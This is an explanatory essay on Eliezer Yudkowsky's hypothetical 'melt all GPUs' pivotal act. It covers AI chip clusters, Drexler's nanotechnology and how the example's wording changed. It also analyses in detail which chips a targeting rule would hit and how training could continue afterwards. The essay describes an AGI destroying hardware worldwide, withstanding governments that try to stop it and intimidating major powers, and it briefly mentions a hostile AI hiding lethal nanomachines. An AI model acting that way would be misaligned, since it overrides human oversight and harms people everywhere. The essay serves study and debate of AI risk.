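# Melting all GPUs with nanomachines as an illustration of a pivotal act

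## AGI, GPUs, nanomachines and pivotal acts

"Melt all GPUs" is a hypothetical plan from the AI safety literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used it since 2021 to show how much a well-behaved artificial general intelligence would have to do to make the world safe from badly behaved ones. In the example, the AI builds microscopic machines that destroy the chips on which rival AIs would run. Yudkowsky says he is not proposing it. Understanding the example requires some background on AI hardware, a 1980s proposal for building things molecule by molecule, and the term "pivotal act".

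Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Alignment is the task of making an AI reliably do what its operators intend, without causing serious unintended harm. This is hard partly because engineers train a modern AI until its answers score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and it can score well for reasons that do not apply outside training. When a weak system goes wrong, people notice and fix it. Yudkowsky fears that an unaligned system which plans better than its operators would leave them no chance to fix anything, and that everyone could die as a result.

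### Why large AI systems need clusters of GPUs

A large AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers that determine the output for a given input. Training usually starts from random numbers. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction to adjust each number to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this cycle a great many times.

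Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of them at once, so they finish far sooner than chips that do a few at a time. Engineers designed GPUs to compute the colours of many pixels in parallel, and the same design suits neural networks very well. Some companies have since made chips for AI alone, such as Google's TPUs. "AI accelerator" is the general term for all of these chips.

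A single GPU would still be much too slow, and the largest models do not fit into one chip's memory. Developers therefore split the calculation across a cluster of thousands of chips, which exchange results over a fast network as they run. Even so, the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Clusters have grown quickly since. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could have done around 70 runs of that size in the same period.

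Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how many GPUs a single site could hold in 2026. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. *Colossus 2* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, matches satellite pictures of the site to the chip counts in SpaceX's stock-market filing. The first stage had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and the second 110,000 of the newer GB300. By June 2026 the company had added at least 220,000 more GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement. In mid-2024 the leading data centers had the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Colossus 2 has since grown to the equivalent of 1.475 million, according to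 Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

These chips do not all work on one model. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that, in general, operators can divide a data center among many users and jobs. But SpaceX, the owner, does intend the site to work as a unit, and its *S-1/A* filing describes it as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

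So a project that wants to train a leading model with the methods of 2026 needs a very large number of highly specialised chips. Yudkowsky's example involves GPUs because of this dependence. Someone who wanted to stop every such project at once, and could not persuade or outlaw them, could target the physical hardware they all need.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The idea of the microscopic machines comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2023) starts his argument by contrasting two ways of making things. With what he calls bulk technology, people have made everything from flint axes to silicon chips by cutting, heating or etching trillions of atoms at a time. A molecular technology would instead handle atoms and molecules individually and put each where the design specifies.

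Drexler cites living cells as evidence that nanomachines can work. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions from a strand of RNA and link small molecules in the specified order to make a protein. Some proteins act as motors, struts and bearings. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins and use them as a first generation of tools. But proteins are poor building materials because they stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot. Engineers would therefore use the first tools to build a second generation from tougher materials, such as ceramic, metal or diamond.

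The central machine of the second generation is the assembler. A program would direct it to hold a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let a bond form, and move to the next spot. Drexler writes that assemblers could in this way "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". An assembler is itself such a pattern, so assemblers could build more assemblers.

That last step matters most for the GPU example because it could turn a small number of machines into a very large number. A machine that copied itself once an hour, and whose copies did the same, would have more than a billion descendants after thirty hours, if materials and energy held out. Drexler's chapter also describes two other devices relevant to the example. A disassembler would take an object apart a few atoms at a time, and Drexler thought it would work on anything, since no material is wholly immune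 to corrosion. A mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage would fit in a box about the size of a bacterium, so very small machines could carry elaborate instructions.

Most laboratories today mean something else by "nanotechnology". The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy points out that the broad term covers carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes, none of which can manufacture large objects under programmed control. Drexler's version is usually called "molecular nanotechnology". In 2026 no self-replicating nanomachine of this kind exists. The nearest thing is life, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, offer as the most obvious proof that replication at the molecular scale is possible. A bacterium copies itself, but it can build only a limited range of things, and Drexler concedes that no cell makes diamond fibre.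 He expected assemblers within ten to fifty years, a range that ends in 2036 counting from the first edition, but whether anyone can build them is still disputed.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The remaining term, "pivotal act", comes from Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky and others wrote reference articles about alignment in the 2010s; the forum LessWrong now hosts them. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This sets a very high bar, since the act must leave humanity either having won or much more likely to win. Arbital doesn't count a cure for cancer, which would save millions of people, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. It excludes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, for the same reason.

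Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive. It also includes a limited-scope AGI that would "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", preferably only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Melting all GPUs is an example of the second kind. In discussions of this example, "pivotal act" nearly always has the narrower meaning of an action that stops others from building an unaligned AGI.

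Arbital calls the definition of "pivotal act" "guarded", meaning that readers should resist attempts to stretch it, because of how people argue about research money. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment, a subject on which a paper is sure to get finished. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each step may be true, but unemployment among drivers is one of hundreds of influences on relations between states, and removing it would barely change the danger. Arbital's test for such arguments is whether the proposed act adds to a large pool of good things with many other sources, or produces something that would not otherwise have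 happened.

The meaning of the term has also changed. Until November 2021, the same article applied "pivotal" to any event that decided the world's future, for better or worse, and its first example was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. On 16 November, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor restricted the word to good events. The old usage had made ordinary questions ambiguous. For example, the easiest pivotal act looks much easier if destroying the world counts as one. Bad events of this size are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both kinds. Earlier writings may use "pivotal" in the wider sense.

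One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act involves an AI that is not allowed to model human minds in any detail but can build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use it to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. A day outside would last about 27 years for them. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the act would not save the world by itself. It counts as pivotal, though, because it replaces rushed work in the middle of a race with decades or centuries of unhurried work, and because the uploaded researchers would not exist without the AI.

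The contrasting example is an AI that only proves theorems. People choose the theorems in advance, the AI writes proofs in the formal language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (the standard foundation of mathematics), another program checks them, and the proofs are then discarded. The operators learn only that a given theorem has a proof, which leaves the AI almost no way to influence anybody. But nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. The device might speed up mathematics, and mathematics might help with alignment, but this would again be one contribution among many. Arbital allows that a reader might think of a brilliant use for the device tomorrow, in which case MIRI would treat it as a priority.

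Together, the examples raise the question that Arbital puts at the centre of all work on limited AI: which pivotal act could an AI perform such that an AI built only for that act would be much safer to build? It is easy to make something safe if it doesn't have to be useful, and Arbital gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

Some LessWrong readers object to the whole concept of a pivotal act because it divides a continuous range of actions in two and draws all the attention to heroic ones, whereas a nuclear power station, for example, is safe because of many modest layers of protection. Arbital's wording leaves the boundary vague. An act that raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is only "highly desirable", with a large gray area between them. Defenders of the term reply that a plan must at some point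 end the period of danger, and that many plans that sound helpful never do, even in combination. They count a delay of a few years as pivotal only if somebody also has a plan for using those years.

The call for a pivotal act comes from a worry that even if the first AGI project is safe, a later one may not be. Arbital compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are disastrous ones. Most cards are not aces, and the dealing continues after each of them. Suppose the most careful laboratory in the world builds an AGI that does exactly as it is told, and uses it to cure diseases. The laboratory's competitors still have their chips and staff, and will probably have the same know-how before long. If ten projects each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be only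 about 35%.

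## What Yudkowsky said about melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky set out the example at some length on 5 September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo is more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky. They talked on the chat service Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator, and published the transcript that November. Ngo began with one reason for his optimism, that at some point AIs will do most of the work of aligning other AIs, and asked which kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult.

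Yudkowsky argued that once developers can build AGI and scale it up to dangerous levels, there will be, at best, three months to two years in which only a very few groups have it. During that time, each group could decide not to scale its AGI to the point where it destroys the world, but afterwards too many others will have the code. He concluded that somebody has to perform a pivotal act during that period. He thought this would take an AGI, because he knew of no sufficient act that people could perform without one. If such an act existed, he said, they could do it right away.

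Yudkowsky wanted the least dangerous act that would still be enough, and he had a candidate but didn't name it. He said that he usually avoids the subject by talking about a different act, which is powerful enough but not the easiest to align: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." "Open-air" means that the machines work out in the world, not in a sealed laboratory. The "only" makes the task much harder, since the machines must leave everything else alone. Yudkowsky said that the open world contains so many complicated details that the act would take "tons and tons of alignment work", and that "we should do some other thing instead". The word "usually" suggests that he was already in the habit of using this example.

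Ngo suggested a different pivotal act: having the AGI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than having it design nanosystems, because the AGI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought designing nanosystems was lethally dangerous too, but less so, and he hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by running a superintelligence only on nanosystem design. He therefore didn't object to using nanotechnology, but he thought sending the machines over the whole Earth to find GPUs was needlessly hard.

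On 6 November, before publication, he asked people who summarise the conversation to write that he sketched a hypothetical in September 2021, not that something is his "main scenario". He chooses his points to suit the person he is talking to, so readers often wrongly infer from them what he considers central. The warning applies to the GPU example more than to most, since he picked it because it was convenient in argument.

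### How the wording changed

Melting every GPU once would leave the fabs (the factories that make the chips) able to produce more. Yudkowsky did not address this in the sentence from September 2021, but he did in his comments under the published transcript. A reader proposed a cruder act that needs no AGI, a nuclear strike on every fab on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the fabs, or algorithms would have improved enough for the old GPU farms to run an AGI. The reader objected that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

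In the same thread, Yudkowsky gave a version of the GPU example that he did count as pivotal. In it, the nanomachines melt all the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", rather than cause a short and costly delay. The word "unlock" implies that somebody could later lift the ban.

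The following June, Yudkowsky (2022) went back to a short wording in *AGI ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Under item 6 he argued that the first groups to have AGI must carry out a pivotal act, and gave "burn all GPUs" as his usual example, with nanomachines that "hunt down" the chips. He did not mention new GPUs there, and some readers took him to mean a single act. One of them thought it far too weak, because people would regard it as terrorism, jail the culprits, rebuild the GPUs and carry on, and AI safety would become taboo. Another called it a stalling tactic, but someone else had always understood the burning to be persistent.

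A longer comment by Yudkowsky supports the persistent reading. He wrote of burning all GPUs in clusters larger than four and preventing any new clusters, "including the reaction of existing political entities to that event". The act thus includes withstanding people who would try to shut the project down, build new GPU factories or hide clusters from the machines.

Another participant said that if Iceland did this, it would have to stop other countries from bombing its AGI project and keep destroying new GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next. If somebody bombed the servers or arrested the researchers, the attempt would have failed. The reader who had found the act too weak now agreed that it would be strong enough, but complained that it was "very badly described as merely 'melt the gpus'".

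| Version | What the machines destroy | New systems | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky, September 2021 | All GPUs | Not mentioned | Self-replicating nanosystems in the open air |
| Yudkowsky's comment on the transcript, November 2021 | All GPU farms | None with more than one networked GPU | Nanomachines |
| Yudkowsky, item 6, June 2022 | All GPUs | Not mentioned | Nanomachines that hunt down the chips |
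| Yudkowsky's longer comment, 2022 | All GPUs in clusters larger than four | No new clusters, whatever governments and interest groups do | Not specified |

The short and long versions describe different operations. "All GPUs" includes the graphics card in a teenager's gaming computer, which the long versions, about farms and clusters, would spare. The long versions also call for permanent enforcement instead of a single raid. Yudkowsky did not explain why the limit went from one GPU to four, but the change hardly matters when a site like Colossus 2 holds hundreds of thousands of chips. The ban on new systems matters much more, because without it the act would fail by the standard he applied to the nuclear strike on the fabs, and sooner, since the fabs would still be standing. The long versions are therefore the better guide to what he meant.

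None of Yudkowsky's four versions requires secrecy, and the longest assumes that governments will find out and react. Under item 11 of the list, he remarks that an AI would not get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Item 2 does describe hidden nanomachines, but as a way a hostile AI might kill everyone. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. It was a reader who brought secrecy into the discussion of the GPU example. The reader thought that scientists would turn against the alignment team and that only secrecy and propaganda could prevent it.

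### What he used the example for

Yudkowsky gave Ngo three reasons for using the example. It indicates roughly how powerful an AI has to be to perform a pivotal act and how politically unacceptable any such act is, and it lets him say truthfully that he is not proposing melting the GPUs.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test other people's alignment proposals. Somebody who hears only that an AI must be "powerful enough" can imagine whatever level of power suits their plan. In *AGI ruin*, he suggests asking of any clever-sounding proposal how it would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He claims that many proposals fail this test, either because the system clearly could not do anything so powerful, or because a system that could would not be easy to align. For contrast, he imagines setting GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, loose on Twitter to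 provide scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool", but that it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky discusses political acceptability in terms of the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians will seriously consider at a given time. He told Ngo that no sufficiently powerful act lies inside it. He doubted that one lies even within the range acceptable to effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By June 2022 he had added that he expected all known pivotal acts to stay outside the window. Melting all GPUs illustrates roughly how far outside he means, since it would destroy expensive property in every country at once.

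One reader of the transcript asked whether a major government would back the team. If not, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest them, confiscate the AGI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he could not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to melt the GPUs, even with alignment solved. He could just about imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. But he did not expect the owners or local governments of the big AI laboratories to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. He called this a "sociological problem" on top of the technical one. He said it looked a lot less impossible than the technical problem, but he did not know how to solve it.

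The reader was not convinced that Singapore would be enough, because larger states would be very tempted to seize the AGI and its team, and Singapore would be under heavy legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this by saying that machines that can find and melt GPUs anywhere could probably melt other things with little extra difficulty, or their owners could credibly threaten to do so. But an AI that intimidates the major powers does much more than remove chips, so the example's short name is again misleading.

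Every sufficient act is outside the Overton window, so anyone who names one must expect outrage. If Yudkowsky named the act he preferred, he would have to defend it. When somebody says "How dare you?!" about melting the GPUs, he can reply that he doesn't plan to do that. One LessWrong reader asked whether this had ever reassured any concerned person, given that Yudkowsky says in the same passage that he favours something similarly extreme. Another answered that it did reassure them. People who discuss policy tend to hear any mention of an action as advocacy, and disowning the example makes it clearer that the discussion is theoretical.

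Yudkowsky's denial is true but narrow. He rejects this particular plan, but he openly affirms the general idea that somebody will have to do something drastic with an AGI.

### Whether his descriptions are consistent

Yudkowsky has called the act "unrealistic", "needlessly difficult" to align and a "mild overestimate" of what a pivotal act requires. At first sight, the last two descriptions conflict, because an act that involves a huge amount of unnecessary alignment work would seem to be more than a mild overestimate.

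They are consistent if the power an act requires and the difficulty of alignment are separate scales. On this reading, the GPU melter needs a little more capability than the act Yudkowsky prefers, but far more details have to go right in its instructions. The phrase "mild overestimate" supports this reading, since he applies it to "the rough power level" and to the level of machine cognition required, not to the alignment work. "Unrealistic" is also consistent with it, because he used that word for an act that nobody would choose and nobody is in a position to carry out, which leaves open whether it would work.

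In a parenthesis in *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky explains that he calls burning all GPUs a "mild" overestimate because otherwise it would be the minimal pivotal task "and hence correct answer", and he could no longer deny advocating it. If the act took exactly the minimum power, no smaller act would be enough, and anyone who believes that somebody must perform a pivotal act would have to recommend this one. If it took less, it would be a poor example because it would not save the world. If it took vastly more, he could easily deny advocating it, but readers would learn little about the power required, because a critic could answer that the real act might need only a fraction as much. Only an act slightly above the minimum lets him deny advocating it and still shows roughly how much power is required.

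This argument is incomplete if the minimum refers to power alone. An act could need exactly the minimum power and still be the wrong choice, because another act of equal power was easier to align. Yudkowsky said something close to this to Ngo in 2021, when he said that the power level seemed "around" right and that the act he had in mind was "more alignable". The denial therefore doesn't strictly depend on the act needing more than the minimum power, only on there being a better act, which he says there is.

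However, separating the two scales weakens his use of the example as a test. An alignment proposal might fail on the GPU melter because it cannot control any system that powerful, which would be a serious fault. But it might also fail because it cannot handle the endless details of open-air operation, which Yudkowsky says a sensible plan would avoid. The second kind of failure is weak evidence about whether the proposal would be good enough for an easier pivotal act. Neither the conversation nor the list describes the act he prefers, so readers cannot compare it with the GPU melter and have only his word that the overestimate is mild.

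### The 2023 proposal to shut down GPU clusters

In his 2023 article for *Time* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky openly called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs. He wanted them to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, lower the limit over the years as algorithms become more efficient, and track all GPUs sold. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium.

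Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal has much the same aim as his longer versions of the example, which is to get rid of existing clusters and stop anyone from building new ones. But governments would do this through laws, treaties and if necessary force, without nanomachines or AGI. In September 2021 he had said that he knew of no sufficient act that people could perform without a superintelligence. In *AGI ruin*, he wrote that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2023 he proposed something close to that halt, with a falling limit on computing power to compensate for progress in software, though he could propose it without expecting governments to adopt it.

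Yudkowsky could not have answered "How dare you?!" as he had before, because he meant this proposal seriously. The proposal does not make the GPU example obsolete, since the example concerns what an AGI would have to do if governments had not stopped the race. Both also raise the question of what to do with the time gained. When an interviewer asked him what the plan would be during a pause, Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement, which is on Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts.

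One listener remembered Yudkowsky saying in a later podcast that people could keep their ordinary gaming GPUs. That matches the versions about GPU farms and clusters, but not the literal words "all GPUs".

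## Which chips would have to go, and how fast they would be replaced

Taken literally, "all GPUs" covers both too much and too little. Nearly every smartphone and laptop contains a GPU, usually on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, so melting the GPU would destroy the whole device. This would wreck billions of phones, as well as most game consoles, which have the same design. It would also leave intact Google's millions of TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which can train very advanced models but are not GPUs.

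The machines would therefore need a more exact rule that they could apply to any object they reached. Yudkowsky's wordings suggest four possible rules, and a LessWrong reader raised a fifth. How good each rule is depends on how many chips there are, who has them and what else the chips do.

### AI chips in use and in production

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold about half of them, but these supplied over 66% of the computing power because its chips are more powerful than average. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* accounts for such differences by converting each chip into H100 equivalents, based on its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and the A100, Nvidia's leading chip until late 2022, counts as about 0.3.

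Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total in H100 equivalents was, by coincidence, also about 20 million. About 16 million of these were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months after a sale, or about 12 million if it takes six. The rest were in crates, warehouses and half-built server rooms, where nanomachines that looked for hot, busy chips would not find them. All of these figures are rough, and Epoch AI's ranges for most individual chip types span a factor of about two.

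The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so the industry added around 13 million H100 equivalents that year. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down the last quarter by company: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. These total about 4.5 million, slightly more than the 4 million implied by Epoch AI's cumulative totals.

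According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, the industry sold 8 or 9 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them that quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is about twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025, which fits the trend.

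The chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing, had only marginal roles. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *AI data centers* attributes 44% of it to 86 sites.

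More than half is therefore somewhere else, and nobody has a complete list of the locations. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. A team that relied on sales records and satellite pictures would miss much of this computing power.

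These totals exclude consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* leaves out chips for self-driving cars and gaming GPUs, although some AI developers use gaming GPUs. Gaming GPUs in computers and consoles probably number in the hundreds of millions, and the smaller GPUs in phones in the billions, so AI accelerators would be well under 1% of all the GPUs in the world. The boundary between the two groups is also getting harder to draw. GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2'26 AIP Quarterly Update report* describes a survey that found 151 companies with more than 290 AI processors on the market, including ones for cars, robots and factory equipment.

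### Five possible rules

| Rule | Spares | Destroys needlessly | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU | Processors with no graphics circuits | Phones, laptops, consoles | TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators that are not GPUs |
| GPU farms | Phones and home computers | Farms that render films or forecast weather | TPU farms, and small sites that work together |
| Clusters of more than four GPUs | Gaming computers and most workstations | Single servers in universities and hospitals | TPU clusters, and groups of four linked over the internet |
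| Any system with more than one networked GPU | Isolated computers | On a literal reading, almost any GPU with an internet connection | TPU clusters |
| Anything above 10^15 operations a second | Phones and most home devices | Single powerful cards, whatever their use | If applied chip by chip, any number of slower chips |

The first four rules all depend on the word "GPU", which leaves their most serious gap. In the Voronoi figures, chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei make up about 29% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and none of them are GPUs. Epoch AI found that Google also held more AI computing power than any other company at that time, mainly because of its TPUs. A literal GPU melter would cripple most of Google's rivals and leave Google well ahead. OpenAI would not depend on GPUs for long either. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has started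 shipping the first chip that OpenAI designed for itself. Yudkowsky presumably means AI accelerators in general, and the rest of this section reads him that way.

"Farm" has no agreed size, and any fixed number would soon be out of date. The record for computing power at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A threshold set to cover only the largest sites of 2024 would cover many ordinary commercial sites a few years later. A threshold that rose to stay just below the current record would spare sites that could have trained any model of 2024.

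Yudkowsky's limit of four GPUs is strict. Nvidia's customers commonly buy H100s in servers of eight, so even one standard server would exceed it, and the newer Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72. The rule would still allow a gaming computer or a researcher's workstation, and it would be easy to check in a building full of identical racks.

His limit of one networked GPU is harder to apply, because both "one" and "networked" are ambiguous. Nvidia puts two pieces of silicon into each Blackwell package. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, and Epoch AI counts the same products as 3 million. By Huang's count, a single Blackwell package would break the rule. Two game consoles on the same home Wi-Fi are also networked GPUs in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky must mean chips with connections fast enough to share one calculation,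 so the machines would have to measure the speed of a connection as well as detect it. They would also need a rule for chips that somebody has unplugged and could plug in again an hour later.

The fifth rule comes from a reader who asked whether the plan was simply to destroy every computer above 10^15 operations a second, and how the nanomachines would recognize a computer. This rule would include TPUs because it is based on speed, not on what the chip is called. The reader added "except humans, of course", a joke about the human brain, which some estimates put at around this rate.

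An H100, a leading chip of 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which is almost exactly the limit, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A chip's speed depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A chip that does 3 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits would be under the limit in that format but over it at 4 bits, so whoever set the limit would have to specify the format.

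Whether the limit applies to a chip or to a whole system matters even more. An A100 stays below 10^15 even at 8 bits, so a limit on individual chips would permit a cluster of a hundred thousand A100s. A limit on systems would forbid that cluster, but it would be very strict. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model by xAI (now SpaceXAI), which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A system at the limit would need almost 16,000 years to repeat it. The team could raise the limit a hundredfold to spare many harmless machines, and the same run would still take more than a century. But under a limit on systems, the team would again have to decide which chips belong together.

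All five rules classify chips by their hardware, because a machine cannot easily detect how a chip will be used. The same chips do very different work. At Meta, many run the models that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five leading developers used about 6.1 million, well under half of the 16 million probably in operation.

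Melting only those 6 million chips would leave the rest of the economy alone, but the remaining 10 million could be switched to the same work. A site's owner is often not its user, since cloud companies own most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The user can also change quickly. In 2026 SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

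One LessWrong reader described the choice as a curve. The more computers the machines destroy, the more they slow AI, until destroying every computer stops it completely, but the more they also disrupt supply chains and everything else that depends on computing. Each of the rules is a point on that curve. A persistent ban on systems above a certain speed, whatever chips they use, seems closest to what Yudkowsky wants if the limit is somewhat above a single server. It would still destroy a great deal that has nothing to do with AGI.

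### A rule that is wrong once in a million

If the machines inspected 20 billion connected devices and misjudged one in a million, they would destroy 20,000 devices by mistake. Most would be things like phones and televisions, but some would be in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. The same error rate would leave only 20 of the 20 million AI chips intact, which would be harmless.

The imbalance arises because the targets are so rare, with a thousand ordinary devices for every AI chip in this example. If the machines mistook one ordinary device in a thousand for a target, they would destroy about one for each chip they were meant to melt. At an error rate of one in a hundred, which would be excellent for many purposes, they would destroy ten per chip, or 200 million devices in total.

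Two complications make the example worse. First, a permanent ban requires permanent inspection. If the machines checked every device once a day and each check carried a fresh one-in-a-million risk, they would destroy more than 7 million devices a year. Real errors would probably not be independent from day to day, since a device that passed on Monday would normally pass on Tuesday too. But the same consistency creates the second complication: identical devices would fail together, which an average error rate does not capture. If the machines mistook one model of hospital scanner for an AI server, they would destroy every scanner of that model, everywhere, perhaps within hours.

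Mistakes that leave chips intact also tend to come in groups. Twenty chips that survive by chance in twenty different cities are no use for training a large model, but a smuggled batch that the machines miss, or a new chip type that their instructions do not cover, could be. At the end of 2025, 1% of the total stock was equivalent to 200,000 H100s, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's if somebody can bring the chips together.

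### Training without the forbidden chips

Readers of the LessWrong threads proposed three ways of training AI after the GPUs were gone. The simplest was to use central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. One reader recalled research from about 2016 in which a CPU farm competed with the GPUs of the time, but admitted that the researchers worked for Intel, which sells CPUs.

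Another commenter, writing in 2022, put the advantage of GPUs at about 20-fold and expected it to last. The commenter cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given result halves every 16 months. At that rate, it would take about six years to make up a factor of 20. The commenter argued that it would take longer, because researchers find improvements by running many experiments and would run far fewer on slow processors. Eventually, perhaps nobody would want to pay for the next generation of chip factories, since each generation is much more expensive than the last.

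This argument is persuasive about the speed of research, but a rich organisation can use more CPUs instead of waiting for them to catch up. An H100 can sustain perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, about 40% of its peak at 16 bits. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. If each CPU were 20 times slower than an H100, it would take nearly 3 million CPUs. They would be hard to connect and very expensive to run, but a large cloud company or a major government might manage it. A ban limited to accelerators would stop nearly everyone except the most determined and best-funded projects, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about most. A limit on whole systems would also cover CPU farms.

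The proposal about sparse networks starts from the "lottery ticket hypothesis". Researchers found that a large untrained network contains much smaller networks that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. If most of the connections are unnecessary, a CPU can skip them, while a GPU gains little because it works best on full grids of numbers. A reader pointed to the company Neural Magic, which had removed connections from trained models until they ran well on CPUs. The reader concluded that the nanomachines might have to destroy all computers and prevent people from ever rebuilding them.

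The commenter who defended the GPU ban answered that somebody has to train the large network before anyone can find the small one inside it. The reader then suggested starting with a small network, growing it during training and repeatedly cutting it back. The commenter doubted this would work, because the network becomes dense again each time it grows, and dense networks suit GPUs.

Events since 2022 support the commenter on training. Developers have found many ways to save computation, but they have used the savings to train larger models. Epoch AI calculates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If sparse training on CPUs had become a real alternative, somebody would probably have used it, because AI companies cannot get as many accelerators as they want. However, this evidence only shows what companies do when they compete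 to build the best model with the best chips, and an AGI might need less computation than they use.

The reader's point is stronger for running existing models. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Melting the chips would not erase the files that contain trained models, and people could still run at least the smaller ones on the surviving computers. The ban would have come too late if one of those files contained a dangerous AI.

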